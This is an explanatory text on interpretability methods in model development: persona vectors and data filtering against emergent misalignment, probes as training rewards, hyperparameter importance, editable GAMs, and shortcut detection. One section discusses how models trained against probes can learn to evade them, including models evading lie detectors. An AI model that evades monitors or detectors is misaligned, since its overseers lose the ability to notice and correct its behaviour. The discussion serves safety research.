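Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to estimate, with less computation, which examples would teach a language model a trait such as flattery. The method starts with a plain-language description of the trait. The model then answers questions, sometimes under instructions to show the trait and sometimes under instructions to avoid it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the persona vector is the average of the activations for the first group of answers minus the average for the second. Moving the model's activations in the direction of this vector tends to make the trait stronger.

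To score a training example with prompt $x$ and response $y$, one compares that response with the response $y'$ that the model would already give:

$$\text{score} = v^{\top}\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

Here $v$ is the persona vector and $a$ is the average activations over a response. If the training response lies at 3 along the vector and the model's own response lies at 1, the score is 2, and training on this example should push the model toward the trait. If both lie at 3, the score is zero, and the model has little to learn from the example. Generating the model's own response $y'$ for every example is the slow part. A shortcut called the vector filter skips this step, so it also flags examples that resemble what the model already does.

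Kowal and colleagues connect this score to influence functions. They replace the prediction $f$ with the strength of the trait in the model's activations, and call the resulting method Concept Influence. If we ignore the Hessian and the ways in which different inputs share parameters, Concept Influence reduces to roughly the persona-vector score. These are drastic simplifications, so the case for using the persona-vector score, which takes less compute, depends on experiments.

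The researchers tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Four datasets each mixed harmless examples with an equal number of bad ones, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code. They scored every example, retrained a 7-billion-parameter model on selected parts of the data, and had a language model rate how "evil" its answers were from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-scoring examples lowered the rating. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could produce a higher rating than training on the full mixture. With insecure code, the full mixture gave a rating near 1, and the highest-scoring examples alone gave one about ten times as high.

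Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets but took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, about the same as ordinary influence functions. The persona-vector score took 142 seconds and the vector filter 57. Both did well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour under test, as with harmful opinions. They were much less reliable for mathematical mistakes, which don't resemble evil behaviour even if training on many of them produces it. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on these mistakes.

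The same team also tried a real dataset of human-written conversations, 2% to 3% of which were toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil rating of 0.8. The safety gain is small in absolute terms, but matching the score with a twentieth of the data is useful in itself.

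*DataShield* (2026) scores apparently harmless training examples along a direction for compliance. It uses the activations at the last token of the prompt in place of the model's own response, so it doesn't need to generate one. Training two open models on the 1,000 riskiest examples made them much easier to trick into harmful answers, while training on the 1,000 least risky preserved their safety.

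### Filtering preference data

Much post-training uses preference data, which gives an accepted and a rejected response for each prompt. A common way to train on these pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Xiao and Aranguri studied an unintended effect of DPO on OLMo 2 7B, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, if they included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

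Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that a model had previously refused but now complied with. They averaged the difference in activations between the new responses and the old refusals, then looked for preference pairs whose accepted and rejected responses differed in the same direction. Many of the top-ranked pairs appeared to be mislabeled, with compliance accepted and refusal rejected. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78%, but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. Removing the data from the worst four of the twenty language models that had written the responses reduced harmful responses by 84%.

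Their method did better than a gradient-based method and a language model that graded toxicity, except when they removed only a few pairs. Scoring the dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the language model. These figures exclude the cost of building the probe, which began with generating 8,000 prompts and sampling 100 responses to each under several conditions. A developer who can reuse the probe on many datasets therefore saves more.

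A developer has to know about a behaviour before building a probe for it, so Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) looks for behaviours that nobody has specified. As *Where do LLM values come from* explains, the method uses labelled internal features from a sparse autoencoder to find what the accepted responses contain more of than the rejected ones. Its predictions, made before training, accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model then learned. In Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs, the method found examples that reward invented web links, praise for nonsensical physics, and fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

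To check the method, Goodfire added mentions of goblins to some of the training responses. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, and the method found the cause and removed the effect. The interventions only partly reduced the real problems, which were invented links and flattery about physics. Goodfire sells a product based on this work, so independent tests would be valuable. Ai2 (2026), the institute that publishes OLMo, points out that the work depended on access to the individual preference pairs and intermediate models. For most commercial models, only the developer has these.

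Internal features can also help remove redundant training examples. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) represents each example by how training on it would affect a model's internal features. Its procedure goes through the examples from strongest effect to weakest and keeps each one only if it differs enough from those already kept, which avoids dropping both copies of a duplicate.

### Comparisons with random removal and a language model

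Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports the most discouraging results for filtering. They fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours to reduce, including heavy use of bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For every behaviour except refusal, no method reliably beat removing the same number of examples at random.

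Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% of examples most associated with it made no difference. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced most of the behaviours to some degree. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned these behaviours in earlier training as parts of an assistant's character, and that almost any assistant-like data can bring them out. However, their fine-tuning was only a rough imitation of the real process, and the resulting model gave a usable answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model.

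Xiao and Aranguri's result is consistent with this, because the behaviour they reduced was a failure to refuse. Filtering also worked in a simpler test, where Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and had each method choose 6,000 of the 12,000 to remove.

| How they chose the examples to remove | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
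|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Differences in activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model reading each example | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The language model did best, probably in part because risky financial advice is easy to recognise in text. Influence functions removed more risky examples than the activation method but left about twice as much misalignment, so the examples they missed must have mattered more. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that probes on a small model selected fine-tuning data about as well as DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, and that both generally beat random selection. When a person could recognise the problem by reading an example, it makes sense to start with a language model, and a probe mainly saves money. Internal features are more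 useful when nobody knows what to look for.

### Probes as rewards

Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards outputs, is straightforward when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. But checking a long biographical answer requires looking up every claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to provide a reward with less work. The method is based on the idea that a model's activations often carry information about whether a claim is true, even when the model states the claim confidently.

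The Goodfire team worked with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, labels claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not. The researchers train one probe to find claims and another to predict these labels.
2. When the second probe flags a claim as probably false, Gemma must decide whether to keep, retract or correct it, and write the retraction or correction.
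3. Further probes, trained on Gemini's grades, estimate whether this has fixed the problem. Their score, multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance, is the reward.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts Gemma to earn more reward, over 360 training steps.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from Gemma making fewer false claims when it wrote unaided. Another 13 came from retractions and corrections that fixed a false claim. The other 35 came from inserting these retractions and corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The full reduction therefore requires running the probes whenever people use the model and generating 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, the original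 Gemma made roughly 31% fewer false claims.

Gemma became more accurate while making about as many checkable claims per answer (63.6 before training and 63.4 after). Most benchmark scores barely changed, although one test of general knowledge fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The probes caught only 56% of false claims, and 42% of those they caught remained unresolved.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,000. They did not run that version, so nobody knows whether it would have trained a better model. They compared the probes with Gemma's own written grades for choosing the best of 256 corrections, and the probes led to a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher. Gemini also graded the final results, so any consistent mistakes it makes could affect both the training and the evaluation.

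### Can a model learn to evade the probe?

Critics object that training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable. Training can lower the probe's score either by removing the behaviour or by changing how the model represents it, so that the probe no longer detects it. In the second case, the behaviour remains and developers have lost a means of noticing it. Some writers on AI safety call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and training on interpretability* applies the objection to Goodfire's work, arguing that optimisation pressure on any interpretability method eventually degrades it.

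Prasad and colleagues reply that their reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes corrections written by the model in training. The model in training therefore can't increase its reward by changing its own activations unless its text changes too. It could still learn to write text that fools the probes, but Gemini's grades showed that the corrections improved during training. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. The researchers accept that the model might learn to evade the probes with more training.

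Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tested the objection more directly on a small version of Gemma. In one experiment, a probe chose the least and most toxic of five responses to each prompt to form a preference pair for DPO. This reduced the share of toxic responses from 23% to 14%, while using an ordinary text classifier to choose the pairs reduced it to 11%. Surprisingly, new probes trained afterwards detected toxicity better when a probe had chosen the pairs (AUROC 0.926) than when the classifier had (0.770).

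In the other experiment, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added a penalty based on the probe's reading of its activations. Here training could lower the penalty by adjusting the activations directly. Toxic responses rose to 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty, and the training probe became slightly less accurate, which suggests some evasion. Newly trained probes still detected toxicity well. Each condition had one training run and was tested on 100 prompts, so the difference in toxicity is three responses.

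Other studies that Wehner and Fritz review had mixed results. Gupta and Jenner found that models learned to evade simple linear probes during reinforcement learning, but that probes which weigh information across many tokens were harder to evade. Prasad and colleagues used this second type. Cundy and Gleave trained models against lie detectors, and the models learned either to be honest or to evade the detectors, depending on the set-up. As a check, developers can keep some probes out of training or train new ones afterwards. New probes need fresh examples with reliable labels, which are easy to get for toxicity but much harder to get for lies.

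## Tuning, comparing and correcting models

Once developers have features and training data, they train many versions of a model, revising it based on what they find. One thing they change is the hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training, such as the maximum depth of each decision tree or the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. Search software can try hundreds of combinations and return the best one, but this alone doesn't show which settings improved the result.

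### Which settings matter

Functional ANOVA, short for analysis of variance, divides the variation in a model's performance among its settings. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, made it fast enough for everyday use. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train models with many combinations of settings, and record how well each performs on validation data held back from training.
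2. Fit a random forest that predicts performance from the settings, which fills in the combinations nobody tried.
3. For each value of a setting, average the predicted performance over all values of the other settings. The variance of these averages, divided by the total variance, is the setting's share.
4. Do the same for pairs of settings and subtract what each setting explains alone. The remainder is their interaction.

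In symbols, with $\hat y$ for predicted performance and $\theta_j$ for the value of setting $j$, the share is

$$F_j = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[\hat y \mid \theta_j]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}$$

Suppose the lender tries two learning rates and two tree depths, and gets these validation accuracies:

| | Shallow trees | Deep trees |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 80% | 84% |
| High learning rate | 70% | 70% |

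The four accuracies average 76% and have a variance of 38. Accuracy averages 82% at the low learning rate and 70% at the high one, each six points from the overall average, so the variance due to the learning rate is 36. It averages 75% and 77% at the two depths, so the variance due to depth is 1. The remaining 1 is due to their interaction. The learning rate therefore accounts for 95% of the variance, and depth and the interaction for about 3% each.

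Hutter and colleagues tested their method on a program that finds topics in documents, for which they had results for all 288 combinations of three settings. Using 100 of these results, they found that batch size, the number of documents per update, explained 65% of the variation in performance. Another 18% came from the interaction between batch size and a setting for how quickly the program forgets old information. This forgetting setting mattered much more when batches were small. The predictions closely matched the full results. For running time, the forgetting setting explained 54% of the variation and batch size explained 21%.

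A setting can account for a large share of the variance without being worth tuning. If the lender's software already defaults to the low learning rate and shallow trees, changing the learning rate can only worsen the result, and the whole available gain of four points comes from changing the depth. As a partial remedy, Hutter and colleagues suggested counting every result worse than the default as equal to the default. In the example, the learning rate, depth and their interaction then each account for a third of the variance.

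Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSHAP*, measure the benefit of tuning directly. They define the value of a set of settings $S$ as the best performance that a developer can reach by tuning those settings and leaving the rest at their defaults:

$$v(S) = \max_{\lambda}\ \text{performance}\big(\lambda_S,\ \lambda^{0}_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is any combination of settings and $\lambda^0$ is the default. Shapley values divide the total gain among the settings, as they divide a prediction among inputs. For the lender, tuning the learning rate alone leaves accuracy at 80%, while tuning depth alone or both together gives 84%. The learning rate therefore gets 0 percentage points and depth gets 4. If the default were the high learning rate with shallow trees, accuracy would start at 70%. Tuning the learning rate would then add 10 points if it were tuned first and 14 if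 it were tuned second, an average of 12, and depth would get the other 2.

Variance also depends on which values a developer considers. In an example from Wever and colleagues, two settings improve performance equally when each has the right value. If one has two possible values and the other has ten, their variances are 0.25 and 0.09, but their tuning scores are equal.

In one HyperSHAP experiment, on a language model, most of the improvement from one search came from the initial learning rate. The tuning scores showed that momentum, which carries part of each training step over into the next, could have produced a similar improvement. In another experiment, the researchers compared HyperSHAP with functional ANOVA by tuning only the two settings that each method ranked highest. On the two datasets they highlight, HyperSHAP's choices led to better models. These experiments used benchmarks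 that predict the result of each training run instead of performing it. The explanations kept changing noticeably until the researchers sampled about 10,000 combinations of settings, and few developers could afford to train that many models.

### Do only a few settings matter?

van Rijn and Hutter (2017), in *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets*, applied functional ANOVA to 250,195 training runs on 100 datasets. For each of three types of model, a few settings explained most of the variation, and they were often the same ones from dataset to dataset. For random forests, these were the minimum number of examples in a leaf and the number of features available at each split. The first of these nearly always worked best at a small value, so a good default may be enough. The authors still advise tuning every setting when there is enough computing time.

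In *Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting*, Koster and Sigrist (2026) reached a different conclusion for gradient-boosted trees, which add many small trees in sequence. On 59 datasets, every setting they considered could make a material difference. Default values often gave very inaccurate models, and accurate tuning usually took more than 100 trials. The studies aren't directly comparable, because van Rijn and Hutter examined an older form of boosting with fewer settings and measured importance differently. But the newer result is a good reason not to assume that tuning two or three settings will be enough.

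In interviews at Siemens and elsewhere, developers told Decker and colleagues that they lacked help from interpretability methods in choosing hyperparameters, network architectures and models. At least one such method, functional ANOVA, had by then been available as free software for years. One obstacle to using it may be that its scores come late in the tuning process. Hutter and colleagues showed that tuning three of a neural network's eight settings gave good results, often sooner than tuning all eight, but they had chosen the three using data from a full search.

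Some researchers have recently tried to identify the important settings earlier. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) estimates Shapley values from the results of earlier projects, so that developers can narrow a search before starting it. In *Which Hyperparameters Matter?* (2026), Aung, Shin and colleagues begin with a coarse search over two or three values per setting. They compute each setting's effect on accuracy and training time, and discard a setting only if it matters for neither. They train each combination only once, so some of the apparent effects may be due to chance.

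### Comparing versions with equal accuracy

Tuning often leaves developers with several versions that predict about equally well but rely on different inputs. Suppose the lender's existing formula is version A, and version B is

risk score = 0.03 + 1.00 × debt ratio + 0.10 × payments missed in the last 12 months.

Both versions give an average score of 0.38. Suppose they are also right about the same share of past borrowers. The lender still refuses anyone who scores above 0.65. The table compares the versions on two applicants, with each input's contribution measured from the same averages as before.

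| Applicant | Version | Debt ratio adds | Missed payments add | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio 0.5, two missed payments | A | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Refuse |
| | B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.73 | Refuse |
| Debt ratio 0.1, three missed payments | A | −0.12 | 0.50 | 0.76 | Refuse |
| | B | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.43 | Accept |

Version A relies more on missed payments, and version B more on debt. Both versions refuse the first applicant, who would have to reduce their debt ratio to 0.25 to get a loan under version A, but only to 0.42 under version B. The second applicant gets a loan only under version B.

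To compare two versions of a model, developers run both on the same held-out records. They list the cases where the decisions differ and ask someone who knows the business to review them. They also compute attributions for the same records against the same baseline. If they used last year's applicants for one version and this year's for the other, the attributions could change even if the formula had not. When training involves chance, it also helps to train each version several times, since two runs of the same version may differ as much as the two versions do.

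The practitioners whom Hong and colleagues interviewed understandably had no established method for comparing how two versions of a model rely on their inputs. There is no agreed scale for this, as there is for accuracy. Different importance measures give conflicting results, rankings shift from sample to sample, and the two versions may not even have the same features. Deciding whether a difference is bad also takes knowledge of the subject. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a data scientist who routinely trained several models with different hyperparameters, then kept those that were accurate and had also learned the expected trends. Checking the trends is much easier when developers can read them from the model itself.

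### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that developers should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. A post hoc explanation cannot match the black box in every case, because then the black box would be unnecessary. The explanation must therefore be wrong about some people, and the person reading it usually can't tell which ones. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are generally less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features. When many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

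Decker and colleagues present this proposal as one response to the disagreement problem, in which different post hoc methods give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A readable model avoids the problem because the model itself is the explanation. They add that requiring readable models limits developers to relatively simple ones, which is the main objection to the proposal.

For some tasks, no readable model is as accurate as a neural network. An additive model that gave each pixel of a photograph its own contribution could not recognise a dog, because the brightness of one pixel means little without its neighbours. The same is true of single words in a long text. For images, Rudin proposes building readable parts into the network, for instance by making it compare regions of a picture with typical examples from the training data. But people can then read only part of the calculation,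 because how the network measures similarity remains opaque.

Rudin's argument is strongest for models like the lender's, where developers can train a readable model and a black box on the same data and measure any loss in performance from using the readable one. But a readable form isn't always enough. The child-abuse screening model described earlier had 400 features, which confused its users.

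### The pneumonia model

The best-known example of what a readable model can reveal comes from predicting which pneumonia patients will die. The data cover 14,199 patients and 46 features, of which 19 are continuous, such as age, and 27 are categorical, such as a history of asthma. The model is a generalised additive model, or GAM, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

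$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{46}(x_{46})$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$. The model can also include terms for pairs of features. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.853 for the GAM, compared with 0.850 for boosted trees and 0.845 for a random forest, so using a readable model did not reduce accuracy here.

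The asthma term contributes −0.2, which multiplies the odds of death by about 0.82 compared with a contribution of zero, so asthma appears to protect patients. Researchers suspect that patients with asthma survived more often because they got care sooner and more intensively. Nobody has proved this with these data, but it fits what a doctor would expect.

If the explanation is right, the pattern is real and the model's predictions are accurate for patients who receive the usual care. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who gets that care might send asthma patients home because they look low-risk, denying them the care that kept their risk low. Testing on held-back patients would not reveal the problem, because those patients also received the usual care.

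Rich Caruana and colleagues, who published the additive model in 2015, recount that researchers in the 1990s trained a neural network on pneumonia data. A rule-based model trained on the same data revealed the asthma pattern. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they decided against using the network on patients because it might contain similar patterns nobody had noticed.

### Editing the curves

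GAM Changer is a program from Wang and colleagues that lets people edit such curves on screen. To correct the asthma term, the user selects its bar and deletes its effect, which changes the contribution from −0.2 to 0, so asthma neither raises nor lowers the predicted risk. Wang and colleagues report no change in accuracy from this edit. They call it conservative, since asthma may well make pneumonia more dangerous. It is hard to estimate from the data how dangerous asthma would be without the faster care, so setting the right value would require further studies.

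They do report one for age. The predicted risk fell sharply after 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger, perhaps because the data had few patients that old or because people who live that long are unusually healthy. The boosted trees and the random forest had learned the same drop, but it was harder to see there. The team, which included a physician, raised the curve after 100 to the level just before it. Of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program, 28 were in the edited range, and the model now wrongly predicted death for two more of them, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004.

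Overall accuracy is a poor measure of an edit to a small group, so GAM Changer also shows accuracy for the selected patients alone. It also compares their other features with those of all patients. In this case, the comparison showed that the edit disproportionately affected women, who live longer on average. The team also smoothed a jump in risk between ages 86 and 87, which might have led a hospital to give too little care to patients just under 87.

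Editing one curve leaves the others unchanged, so the edit's direct effect is easy to predict. But other features may carry some of the same information. If a model also included a patient's medications, an inhaler could still lower the predicted risk after a user deleted the asthma term. The user would also have to edit any pair terms that included asthma.

### Monotonicity constraints

A monotonicity constraint requires a prediction to move in only one direction as an input increases. The lender might require that more missed payments never lower the risk score. The reasons are partly common sense and partly legal. American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, and one data scientist in finance told Wang and colleagues that odd patterns make those reasons hard to explain to applicants.

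GAM Changer can impose a monotonicity constraint after training by using isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never falls, or never rises, depending on the constraint. Suppose the contributions for zero, one, two and three missed payments should never fall, but are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, based on 100, 100, 300 and 100 borrowers. The contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.3 between one and two missed payments, so the method replaces both values with their weighted average, (100 × 0.5 + 300 × 0.3)/400 = 0.35. The new contributions are 0.2, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.6.

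Developers can instead impose the constraint during training. Tree-boosting software does this by rejecting any split that would move the prediction in the wrong direction. The rest of the model can adjust to the constraint, which may preserve more accuracy, but developers have to check the other curves again.

A physician used the first approach on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Above a normal breathing rate, the predicted risk rose unevenly, although clinical knowledge suggests it should only rise. A straight line would have removed the unevenness, but also a plateau at moderately fast rates. Such rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who are unlikely to have sepsis. Isotonic regression kept most of the plateau. The physician also raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure, accepting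 more false alarms to miss fewer cases. Wang and colleagues note that someone editing a model for prostate cancer screening might do the opposite, because false alarms do more harm there.

People who know the subject can also disagree about the right curve. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a loan model in which applicants with almost no debt looked less likely to repay than those with a little. Five thought this made sense, since people without debt may have little experience with credit. Two of those five still raised the scores of applicants with almost no debt, one because they wanted a consistent trend and expected other features to capture inexperience, and the other because they did not want to punish people for having no debt. Another data scientist was uncomfortable making the change without asking finance experts.

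All seven participants enjoyed using GAM Changer, but one worried that anybody could "just add whatever relationship they want". The program records every edit and lets users undo it, which helps auditors but doesn't prevent bad edits. The participants were volunteers who already used the type of model GAM Changer edits, and the study did not test whether their edits improved the loan model.

### Training with experts' corrections

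Developers can't edit a neural network in this way because it has no separate curve for each input. They can instead use explanatory interactive learning, in which they show experts explanations from a partly trained model and the experts mark where it relies on the wrong thing. Decker and colleagues describe versions that use rules for tables and highlighted regions for images. Some let experts make corrections using familiar concepts instead of individual pixels.

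One way to use the corrections is to add a penalty to the training objective:

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\,a_{ij}^2$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attribution of input $j$ in example $i$, and $m_{ij}$ is 1 if an expert has marked that input as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much training accuracy the developers will give up to follow the experts. For example, if a hospital's logo appears on most X-rays of sick patients, a radiologist can mark the logo as irrelevant, and the penalty discourages the model from using it.

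The penalty acts on the explanation, so it works only as well as the attribution method. The model may also learn the same information from other features. If developers penalised the asthma feature and retrained the pneumonia model, for example, it could recover part of the pattern from features associated with asthma. Deleting a term from a finished GAM does not cause this, because the other terms stay the same.

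## Finding faults before release

A radiologist can mark a hospital's logo as irrelevant only after someone notices that the model relies on it. Reviewers try to notice such faults before release, but a good test score can make this harder by leading them to believe there are none.

### Why a good test score can hide a shortcut

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but is not a sound basis for it. Suppose a hospital's logo appears on 95% of its chest X-rays of patients with pneumonia and 5% of its other chest X-rays. A model that uses only the logo is right 95% of the time. Developers usually set aside a random sample of the same X-rays for testing, so the test score is also about 95%. At another hospital, where no X-ray has the logo, the model would miss every case of pneumonia.

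In a test set of 200 X-rays, the logo would suggest the wrong answer on about ten, and the model would misclassify all ten. These would look like ordinary mistakes unless a reviewer suspected the logo and scored those ten separately. Checking when each input becomes available catches leaking features, but it wouldn't catch the logo, which is already on the X-ray when the model makes its prediction.

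A model can give correct answers by relying on cues unrelated to its task. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists several real cases. One image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and a pneumonia model relied on markers that differed between hospitals. Other models based their cancer predictions on the staining patterns of particular laboratories. When a simple cue and a complex one both predict the answer, neural networks tend to learn the simple one.

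### The steps of the check

For an image, people usually display attributions as a map in which the pixels that contributed most are brightest. If the logo is bright and the lungs are dark, the reviewer has reason to be suspicious. For a table of features, a ranked list does the same job. A full check has five steps:

1. Pick cases. These should include correct predictions, because a shortcut usually gives the right answer. Some methods choose a few cases that together cover the most influential features. Another, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), computes maps for many images and groups similar ones, so the cases where the model uses the logo may form a cluster.
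2. Compute an explanation for each case.
3. Compare the explanations with what an expert would rely on. It helps if the expert writes this down first, since people easily find reasons for whatever a chart shows them.
4. Form a hypothesis, such as "the model treats the logo as a sign of pneumonia".
5. Test it on altered inputs. The reviewer could add the logo to X-rays that the model calls healthy and count how many predictions change.

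The result of the last step is a probability:

$$P\big(f(x\text{ with logo})=\text{sick}\ \big|\ f(x)=\text{healthy}\big)$$

If 90 of 100 predictions change to "sick", the score is 0.9 and the model clearly relies on the logo. People use the explanation to choose what to alter, not to measure the effect, so a good test of an explanation method is whether it leads them to the right alteration.

### Wolves and huskies

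"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, provides the best-known evidence that explanations can help find faults before release. It describes a deliberately bad classifier, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

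The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten predictions from a model that classified photographs as wolves or huskies. All the students had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the model misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered the same questions after seeing LIME's explanations for the same ten predictions.

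| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the test was fairly easy. Snow is easy to see, both mistakes pointed to it, and nearly half the students had already thought of it. The test also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations.

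The same researchers ran another experiment that more closely resembles a decision about release. They used two classifiers to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first scored 94.0% on held-back posts, partly by using message headers and authors' names. The second, trained after the researchers had removed many such features, scored 88.6%. On newly collected web pages, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%, so a developer who went by the test score would have released the worse model. People recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, compared explanations of the two classifiers and generally picked the better one. Others deleted words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds of deletions, each taking under four minutes, the resulting classifier did much better on the new pages.

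*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which uninformative explanations made participants worse at predicting the model's decisions than having no explanation. The experiments covered six attribution methods with 1,150 online participants, and included a test with wolves and huskies.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

A saliency map that highlights the animal in a photograph looks convincing even if it has little to do with what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them, so that it did no better than chance on new images. Either change should greatly alter a map that reflects what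 the model has learned.

The plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, passed both tests. GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer to highlight broad regions, also passed both. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as they pass back through the network, gave almost the same map after the researchers randomised every layer. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. People can easily mistake an outline of a bird for an explanation of why a model predicted "bird".

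For two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient × input, randomising the weights scrambled which pixels counted for or against the prediction but left the object's shape visible. The shape remains because both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value or its difference from a baseline. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, where black is zero, the background always scores zero, so only the digit's pixels can have a nonzero score.

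Later work found that the results depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP, responded to randomised weights. But passing such a test rules out only one kind of failure, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong thing.

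### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in three datasets: hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, each added to the training images of only one class. The researchers altered inputs, as in step 5 above, to confirm that the models used the shortcuts. They required a score above 0.85 for a model with a shortcut and below 0.1 for a normal one.

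When a reviewer suspects the tag, the obvious test is to compute maps for tagged images and see whether the tag lights up. The researchers measured how closely each map resembled one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. These are the results for the plain gradient:

| Task | Model that relies on the tag | Model that doesn't |
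|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps highlighted the tag both for the model that relied on it and for the model that didn't, perhaps because the tag is a sharp, high-contrast object. For dog breeds, they highlighted it slightly more for the model that didn't rely on it. A reviewer who looked only at the map could therefore reject a sound model.

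A reviewer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at untagged images, which have no tag to highlight. Maps from models with and without the fault did differ on these images, but reviewers rarely have a fault-free copy of their model to compare, and the difference wouldn't tell them the cause. The blurred background was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it.

They also tested TCAV, in which the reviewer supplies examples of a concept, such as stripes, and measures how much the model's predictions depend on it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and gave fewer false alarms than the maps. It missed the blur, and it can't detect a concept nobody thinks to supply.

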